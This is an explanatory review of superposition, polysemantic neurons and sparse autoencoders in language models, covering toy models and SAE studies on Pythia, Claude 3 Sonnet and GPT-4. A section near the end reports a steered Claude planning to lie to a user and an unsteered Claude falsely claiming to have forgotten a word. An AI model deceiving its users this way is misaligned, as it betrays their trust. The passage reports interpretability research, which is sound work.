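The second option is better when $p < I/(1+I)$. If the two features are equally important, each must be active less than half the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, each must be active less than about 9% of the time. Near the threshold, a weight between 0 and −1 can do better than either option, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the change must be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues also compared a few fixed arrangements and found that the best one changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. They call this a phase change, and they saw abrupt changes in trained networks too.

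The change can look smoother in a larger system. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied the width of the same toy model with a large number of features. They found a continuous transition from networks that represent only some features to networks that represent all of them. The width needed to represent all the features grows in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. Individual features could still switch abruptly while the share of features represented rises gradually.

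### Pentagons and polysemantic neurons

When all features were equally important, they settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j \|W_j\|^2 \cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each feature in the triangle scores $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at values such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers thought this result might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly specific to their model.

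The results for correlated features seem more likely to carry over to real networks. The network usually gave orthogonal directions to features that often occur together, while features that rarely occur together tended to share space, often pointing in opposite directions. This fits the car circuit in InceptionV1, where cars share neurons with dogs. When the network didn't have room to represent two correlated features separately, it represented only their sum.

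The basic model has no nonlinearity in its hidden layer and therefore no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there to study the effect on neurons. With dense features, most neurons represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and the two kinds often coexisted in one network. However, the hidden ReLU serves no purpose when the task is only to copy the input, and the network bypassed it where possible.

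They therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require the ReLU. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When there were 100 features and they were sparse enough, the trained network represented more than 40 of the features by sharing neurons among them. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. These neurons look monosemantic when they activate most strongly and polysemantic when they activate more weakly, as researchers had often found in language models.

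The experiments by Elhage and colleagues are convincing evidence that training can produce superposition and that superposition makes neurons polysemantic. They are much weaker evidence about real models, because Elhage and colleagues designed the data to meet the explanation's assumptions. The features are sparse, independent by default, and more numerous than the model's dimensions.

Chan also criticizes how the model treats interference. Any positive interference that the bias doesn't cancel raises the loss, but even large negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. A real network is presumably unaffected by small interference of either sign. If so, the toy model may be wrong about how closely features can be packed.

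### What counts as a feature

To claim that a network has more features than dimensions, one has to be able to count features. In the toy model this is easy, because they are the inputs. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues preferred to count the properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though without much commitment. They also considered two alternatives:

1. Any function of the input. This counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat", so every layer has infinitely many features and the claim becomes trivial.
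2. Any property that people can understand. This would exclude a real discovery by the model, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps to predict how a protein folds.

The definition they preferred fits their picture of a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger one with a neuron for every feature. But applying it requires training the larger network, and even then the result may be unclear. For example, a larger language model may replace a small model's neuron for text in capitals with several narrower ones. By this definition, "text in capitals" might then not be a feature, even though the small model has a neuron for it.

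The assumption that features are sparse restricts the definition further. In Chan's example of a library catalogue, a book's language is a single property that every book has, so it isn't sparse. To fit the theory, we have to replace it with many features, such as "in English" and "in Hindi". The number of features is therefore large partly because of how they are defined.

Shi and colleagues use a definition from earlier work that takes a list of features as given, without defining what a feature is. A layer represents the features in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover all their values to within a chosen error. This makes the claim testable for any proposed list, but the result can depend on the decoder. For two on-off features pointing in opposite directions along one line, a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as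 the features get sparser, but the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either feature. A linear probe could therefore make a feature look poorly represented even when the network can easily decode it.

### Which features have to share

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat a layer's dimensions as a limited resource. They define a feature's capacity by the same formula as $D_i$ and show that the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. In the best allocation, all features that share dimensions would benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if, even at full capacity, it would benefit more than those features from extra capacity, and it gets none if even the first bit of capacity would benefit it less.

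They worked this out for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$ measures how much they consist of rare large values. The network has quadratic neurons instead of ReLUs, and the result is

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_i \ge \lambda &: \text{ own dimension} \\
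\tfrac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v_i < \lambda &: \text{ shared dimensions} \\
v_i \le \tfrac{2}{k-1}\lambda &: \text{ ignored}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how scarce dimensions are. This holds for $k > 3$. Otherwise, no features share.

If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values are two opposite numbers, $k$ is $1/p$. When $p$ is 0.2, features share dimensions only if their importance is between $\lambda/2$ and $\lambda$. When $p$ is 0.01, the range extends from about $\lambda/50$ to $\lambda$. Sparser features therefore share dimensions much more, as in the first toy model.

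This helps explain why a network can have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The sentiment neuron in the model trained on product reviews fits this account. But nobody has measured the importance of features in this sense in a real model, so such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

In the quadratic network, superposed features form one large group in which any feature may interfere with any other, instead of forming pentagons and triangles. This supports the suspicion that the shapes depend on details of the model, while the division into dedicated, shared and ignored features is more general.

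### Polysemanticity with neurons to spare

All of this assumes that neurons are scarce. But polysemanticity can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. Chan describes three ways this could happen without superposition.

The first is that features have orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons. If two features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they don't interfere at all, yet both coordinates respond to both features. A nonlinearity gives the network some incentive to align features with neurons, but training may stop at a solution that is good enough. The task may also require mixing. For example, one way for a network to multiply two numbers is to use

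$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

A network can represent two quantities, $x$ and $y$, with one neuron that responds to $x + y$ and another that responds to $x - y$. A researcher who expected separate neurons for $x$ and $y$ would call both neurons polysemantic, even though the network has enough neurons to give each quantity its own.

The second way is for the network to represent features nonlinearly, so that they have no fixed directions. The third is for it to have no meaningful features, for instance if it memorizes data by looking up arbitrary combinations of bits. Chan considers the known constructions of the third kind too contrived to arise in ordinary training, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity.

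Lecomte and colleagues studied another possibility, which they call incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, random starting weights happen to connect several features most strongly to the same neuron, and regularization or noise during training then preserves the overlap. Suppose each of 1,000 features starts out most strongly connected to a random one of 10,000 neurons. There are about 500,000 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About 50 pairs will therefore share one, even though at least 9,000 neurons have no feature. Reducing the expected number of such pairs to 0.5 would take a million neurons.

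*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports polysemantic neurons in trained networks that have fewer features than neurons. It suggests that training is more likely to produce overlapping representations because there are many more ways to represent features with overlapping sets of neurons than with separate ones. For instance, if three features each use three out of ten neurons, only about 1% of the possible assignments involve no sharing.

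Chan saw something similar in small networks trained on tasks such as computing absolute values. The networks learned polysemantic solutions even when they were wide enough to solve the task perfectly.

Accidental overlap is also more likely when features are sparse. If two features almost never occur together, separating them hardly reduces the loss, so training is unlikely to undo an overlap that arose by accident. Finding that sparser features are more often mixed would therefore fit either explanation.

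### Regions instead of directions

Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues accept that networks may use superposition, but doubt that directions are the right way to describe it. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, they point out that the meaning of a direction can depend on how far along it an activation lies.

Suppose two later neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$. Increasing $h$ from 0.5 to 2 changes their activations from (0.5, 0) to (2, 1), which points in a different direction. When researchers scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar in one layer of InceptionV1, the network classified it as a cheetah, although the direction in that layer had not changed.

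"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes describing a network by regions of activation space. Each ReLU neuron splits the space into a part where it is active and a part where it is inactive, and together the neurons divide it into many convex regions called polytopes. Within one region, the rest of the network is exactly linear apart from a constant offset. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of only a few neurons and should treat inputs similarly. On this view, a polysemantic direction can pass through several groups of regions, each group with a single meaning, and the paper reports finding such monosemantic regions.

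This gives an exact account of a ReLU network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that regions are far harder to reason about than directions. Directions also seem to work well as long as activations stay within their usual range. Chan notes that the scaling result may not apply to modern transformers, which normalize their activations before each layer.

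### Evidence from trained networks

The last matrix of a language model has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, which usually means many times more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses this to explain why wider models perform better. The squared overlap between random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so if interference causes most of the error, doubling the width should halve the error, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 1. The paper reports a measured exponent of 0.91 across a range of open language models, close to this prediction.

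This supports superposition in the output matrix, but it doesn't explain why MLP neurons are polysemantic. The residual stream has no neurons, and the study didn't measure the intermediate layers. The "social security" neurons of Gurnee and colleagues are more relevant. Each responds to several unrelated phrases, but together they identify "social security", as they would in superposition. Still, a few such cases don't show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

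Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn to compute in superposition or only to store features that way, and Shi and colleagues describe a series of studies on the question. Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that its neurons were each processing more than one feature. Bhagat and others (2026) then showed that the task accidentally included some linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

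Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and varied the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again handled only half the features. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more, features shared neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So training can find solutions with shared neurons, but it may not do so just because features are sparse and neurons are scarce.

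In language models, some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words and nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured how similar MLP activations were for pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings, and for pairs that used different words with the same meaning. The same-word pairs had more similar activations in every model. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for same-word pairs and 0.076 for same-meaning pairs.

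About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. The sentences were chosen for their ambiguous words, so this figure doesn't apply to text in general. In GPT-2, a correction for neurons that detect word forms reclassified only about 10% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, though the researchers consider this a conservative estimate. The results are good evidence that common measures exaggerate superposition, but they don't explain most of the polysemantic neurons.

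### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, and researchers could test many of them:

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| One can recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions | Superposition |
| Mixing mostly disappears once a network is wide enough for all its features | Superposition |
| Mixing persists in much wider networks, and different features share a neuron each time training restarts | Chance at initialization |
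| A single rotation gives every feature its own axis | Orthogonal features that don't line up with neurons |
| A neuron's meanings all involve the same word | Detection of word forms |
| A direction changes its meaning when one scales the activations | Regions instead of directions |

Retraining a network from scratch is informative because superposition should not group features entirely at random. In the toy model, which features shared space depended strongly on the correlations between them, which come from the data. If cats and cars shared a neuron in many independently trained networks, chance would be a poor explanation. One could also follow a neuron through training, since an accidental overlap should be present from the start, whereas a neuron could take on a second feature later if the network is short of neurons.

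Shi and colleagues describe work by Kong and others (2026), who gave features more room by splitting neurons into a larger number of neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. This reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where many features had to share neurons. The improvement suggests that the mixing was not a harmless accident, although the wider networks may have had other advantages.

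Superposition also predicts that someone who knows which features overlap can exploit their interference to cause specific mistakes. Shi and colleagues report that Stevinson and others (2026) tested this on small synthetic classifiers. The small input changes that fooled a classifier closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When the layer had a dimension for every class, the learned directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attempts to fool the classifier succeeded.

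Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from each cause. The most direct test is to count the features recoverable from a layer, but this requires a list of candidates. Dictionary learning can supply one, but a long list of interpretable directions does not confirm superposition because, as Barez and colleagues note, these methods can find interpretable features even in a layer without superposition.

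## Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning looks for meaningful directions using only a layer's activations, without a list of concepts. It takes a large collection of activation vectors and searches for a set of directions $d_i$, called the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_i c_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } c_i = 0$$

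With 500 neurons and 4,000 directions, each activation vector gives 500 equations for 4,000 unknown coefficients, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit. Requiring most coefficients to be zero can narrow the choice to one set. The method therefore depends on the same assumption as superposition, that only a few features are active at a time.

Between 2022 and 2024, dictionary features largely replaced neurons as the units that researchers tried to interpret in language models, though dictionary learning is a much older method.

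### From photographs to transformers

Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to short bars and edges, as Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. They cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and searched for a set of patterns from which they could rebuild any patch using only a few at a time. The patterns they found were small edges at particular positions and orientations, much like the stimuli that the cells respond to, although they had not built edges into the objective. They called the method sparse coding.

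Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied dictionary learning to word embeddings. They treated the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" (a piece of clothing or a drawn match) as a sum of vectors for its senses, with more weight on the more common ones. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words throughout Wikipedia and learned new vectors for them. The cosine similarity between the learned and predicted vectors was about 0.9 when they merged only ten pairs, and still about 0.75 when they merged 90% of the vocabulary.

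There are infinitely many ways to split one vector into a sum, so the senses of "tie" can't be recovered from its vector alone. The researchers therefore made all words share one dictionary of about 2,000 directions, called atoms, in a 300-dimensional space, with at most five atoms per word. The atom for clothing then has to work for "blouse" and "trousers" as well as "tie". The five atoms for "tie" were about clothing, sports leagues, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom is presumably a mistake, and the researchers warn that the last one or two of a word's atoms often are. When the method had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20, it found 75% of them, and 65% of its choices were right, which is similar to how non-native English speakers did.

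Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, moved on to BERT, in which a word's vector depends on its context. Since each layer adds to the vector it receives, they learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers. One feature did not distinguish "left" as a verb from its other uses at the input, but by the fourth layer a threshold on it identified the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, though it had to label every word, not just "left".

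Some of their other labels are less well supported. They named one feature "consecutive adjectives" after its top examples, many of which came from reviews, and then edited a review on which its activation was 9.5. Deleting three adjectives from the review's list lowered the activation only to 7.8, while replacing the adjectives with neutral ones like "electronic" lowered it to 6.2. The feature therefore seems to respond to the enthusiastic language of reviews at least as much as to lists of adjectives. Top examples can mislead people about dictionary features, as they can about neurons.

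### How a sparse autoencoder works

Yun and colleagues found the coefficients for each activation vector by an iterative search, which becomes expensive with billions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, computes them in a single step. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d\, c + b_d$$

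The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list $c$, with one coefficient for each dictionary feature. Each row of $W_e$ detects one feature, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. A negative entry in $b_e$ works as a threshold that keeps weak interference from activating the feature. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each direction $d_i$, a column of $W_d$, by its coefficient and adds up the results. The offset $b_d$ represents a typical activation vector, so the dictionary only has to account for departures from it.

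The weights of the language model stay fixed, and training changes only the SAE, to minimize

$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. Any dictionary that can rebuild the vectors would minimize this term, whether or not its directions mean anything. The second term penalizes feature activity, so the SAE has to rebuild each vector using as little of it as possible. Minimizing only the second term would switch every feature off, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The directions also need a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the coefficients tiny and the directions long. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes essentially the same design.

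In the earlier example, the directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ of the three features point to the corners of a triangle. Suppose an SAE has learned these directions exactly, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has offsets of zero.

| Active features, each with value 1 | Activation vector | Coefficients | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, 0, 0 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0 |
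| 1 and 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |

When one feature is active, the SAE reconstructs the input perfectly. When two are active, it identifies the right features but assigns each of them half its true value, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 with one active feature and 0.35 with two.

An SAE with four directions along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), would rebuild every vector exactly, including the pair. But its coefficients for feature 1 would add up to 1.37 instead of 1, which increases the sparsity penalty. If the three features are equally common, and so are the three pairs, the true directions have the lower loss as long as fewer than about 10% of the inputs with any active feature contain a pair. Above that, training would favour the axes, even though the SAE could represent either set of directions.

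Different encoder weights wouldn't completely fix the error for pairs. For the encoder to output 1 for feature 1 whether it occurs alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, its row for that feature would have to be at right angles to both $f_2$ and $f_3$. In two dimensions, only a row of zeros meets that condition, and it can't detect anything. An iterative search that minimized the same loss would give both features in the pair a coefficient of 0.9.

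Bricken and colleagues tried several search methods but preferred SAEs, partly because a search might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly the same features as the model.

### Recovering features from artificial data

The example assumes that the SAE has already found the right directions. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether training finds them, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from an AI company. They generated sparse sums of known random directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained SAEs on the results. For each of the $N$ true directions $f_j$, they took the most similar learned direction and averaged the similarities:

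$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i \, \cos(d_i, f_j)$$

The SAEs recovered nearly all the directions across an almost tenfold range of penalties. Dictionaries up to eight times too large also worked, so the number of true features didn't have to be known exactly. However, a low reconstruction error didn't show that an SAE had found the right directions. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions, as the four axes do in the example.

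The results on a small language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes learned rather different directions, whereas on the artificial data they had learned similar ones. The report also very tentatively estimated that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many people read too much into it. He also suspected that the SAEs had needed more training.

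Sharkey also pointed out that the sparsity penalty makes coefficients systematically too small. A reader of the report illustrated this with a one-feature SAE that has to reproduce the number 2. If $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is $(2 - c)^2 + c$, which is lowest at $c = 1.5$.

### Dictionary features in Pythia

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Sharkey supervised the project. The work mostly used the residual stream, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single GPU.

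They labeled the dictionary features automatically and scored each one by how well its label predicted its activations. For comparison, they did the same for the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Across 150 features per method and layer, the dictionary features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4, they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives.

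The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five dictionary features of one layer, in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Even the best of these labels accounts for only about a third of the variation in activation. The features beat the coordinates of the residual stream, but those coordinates aren't neurons, so the result is little evidence of whether dictionary features are better than neurons.

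Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs on the MLP layers, where they found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons. However, a large share of the dictionary features were dead, meaning they never activated. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score, which left fewer features than neurons.

Dictionaries with fewer features than the layer has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. High interpretability scores are therefore not evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions.

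The causal evidence is better. The models had to complete sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", after an earlier sentence had mentioned Alice and Bob. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a version with another name in place of Bob, then copied the values of selected dictionary features into the original run. They had to change fewer dictionary features than principal components to make the model's predictions match those for the other name. So the dictionary features isolated something the model uses, but they also missed a lot. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction raised its perplexity from 25 to 40, making the model about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

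### Splitting 512 neurons into 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens. The model was about the simplest kind of transformer that has neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without polysemantic neurons, by making activations so sparse that superposition was impossible. Neurons stayed polysemantic anyway, because responding to more than one feature can lower the loss even without superposition. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the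 time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, so they decomposed the activations after training instead.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes SAEs trained on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focuses on one with 4,096 features. Of those features, 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. That left 3,636 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

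The most thorough case study is a feature for Arabic script. Such text makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature doesn't cover all Arabic text, and it missed the prefix "al-" in several places where another Arabic feature was active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, even though the SAE had no information about the model's output during training.

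No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. Only one neuron had any Arabic text among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. The feature's direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest by magnitude are negative. Someone who inspected all 512 neurons would probably not have discovered that the model represents Arabic script separately.

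Bricken and colleagues analysed three more features in the same way, and also looked for matching features in a second model that differed only in its random starting weights:

| Dictionary feature | Correlation with a simple test for such text | Correlation with the best match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (binary data written as letters and digits) | 0.38 | 0.85 |
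| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The low figure for base64 seems to be mostly due to the test, which also accepts other strings of letters and digits. The four features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, since the second model has close matches for them. But the researchers chose all four because a program can recognize the text they respond to, which isn't possible for a feature such as one for fantasy games.

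To find out whether typical features are also interpretable, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from evenly spaced activation levels, not only the highest, so a neuron with a second meaning at moderate activations could not easily pass as interpretable. The rating reflected his confidence in an explanation and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the unit made more likely. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for dictionary features and 0 for neurons, because Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about what the neurons represented.

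This is a very large difference, and automated tests supported it. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, used a label to pick out the tokens that a unit makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for dictionary features and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected by chance. The main reservation is that the model studied has only one layer, with 512 neurons to represent a huge and varied collection of text, so its neurons may be much more mixed than those of larger models. The human ratings also came from a single member of the research team, which limits the comparison even though the rater was blinded.

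### How much of the model the features explain

Good labels are of limited use if the SAE leaves out much of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and computed

$$\text{share of loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the model's loss with the MLP's activations set to zero. The result was 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% for one of 131,072. Since the remainder probably consists of a great many rare features, the last few percent could be the hardest to explain.

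An SAE may also find patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They took this as a sign that training had created the richer features in the original model.

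*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on this, reporting that SAEs get similar automated interpretability scores on randomly initialized and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a feature for one token is easy to label and will score well even though it is uninteresting. But a high automated score can't be evidence that a dictionary feature reflects something the model learned. The feature's effects on the model's output are better evidence, since they depend on weights that weren't used to train the SAE.

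### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results would carry over to a large model by training SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead features grew from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, leaving about 12 million working features in the largest.

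Many features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to bugs in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it also responded to division by zero. Templeton and colleagues then set its activation to chosen values, which they call clamping. When they clamped it to three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

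The best-known example is a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

They also checked whether the SAE features merely duplicated neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. A sample of neurons also looked much less interpretable than a sample of features, both to people and in automated tests. This is better evidence than the residual-stream comparison in Pythia, because it uses actual MLP neurons. But it still compares units from different places, because the features come from the residual stream, which collects the output of many layers.

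The most active features weren't usually the most important. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude correctly answered "Sacramento". Ablation showed that the answer depended on features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. But the California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most important. Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a favourable example. For some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the input or the output and showed no intermediate reasoning steps.

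### Features related to deception

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that could be relevant to safety, and found some for secrecy, manipulation, betrayal after a period of cooperation, and hiding one's strength while waiting for an opportunity. The texts that activated these features most strongly were mostly stories and discussions about people. When the researchers clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

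In another experiment, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't remove a word from its context, but it normally claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

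The researchers warn against reading too much into the existence of features for concepts like lying and betrayal. A model can represent lies without being inclined to tell any, and a model trained on many stories of betrayal would probably have a feature for it. They say the work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety, and they think the more interesting question is when the features activate.

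This caution is justified. A secrecy feature would presumably also be active while Claude summarizes a spy novel, so its activation alone isn't evidence that Claude is hiding something. Using it as a warning sign would require knowing how often it is active during honest behaviour and how often it is inactive during real deception. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure reliably whether a feature responds to all the text it should. The clamping experiments set the feature to five times its maximum, far outside the range the model normally encounters, so they show that the direction can cause deceptive behaviour, but not that it does so without intervention.

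### GPT-4 and a better sparsity constraint

The following month, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described an SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. Their main change was to drop the sparsity penalty. Their encoder, called TopK, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero:

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad L = \|x - \hat x\|^2$$

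This lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, and the loss no longer shrinks the coefficients. At the same sparsity, TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than the standard SAE, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. But TopK can't remove errors that come from computing the coefficients in one step. In the triangle example, TopK with $k = 2$ would still give each of the pair a coefficient of 0.5.

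Gao and colleagues also mostly solved the problem of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their experiments died. They started training with the encoder's weights equal to the decoder's, and added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the others. In the largest SAE, only 7% were dead.

Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction worsened its predictions to about the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. By the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. The second result looks much better because it is measured against a model whose whole residual stream has been set to zero. That destroys the model, so nearly any reconstruction is an improvement. The percentages for different SAEs are therefore comparable only if removing the activations does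 similar damage in each case.

Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally did better on the quality measures they tried, such as whether a single feature could identify a text's language or sentiment. But they note that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't always mean better features. An infinitely large dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation vector, so it would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature without explaining anything.

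### Back to images

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and many of the features respond to them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on photographs of the bridge. A feature for hidden backdoors in software also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These features resemble the multimodal neurons in CLIP. Because the SAE's training data contained no images, the link between text and pictures must come from Claude.

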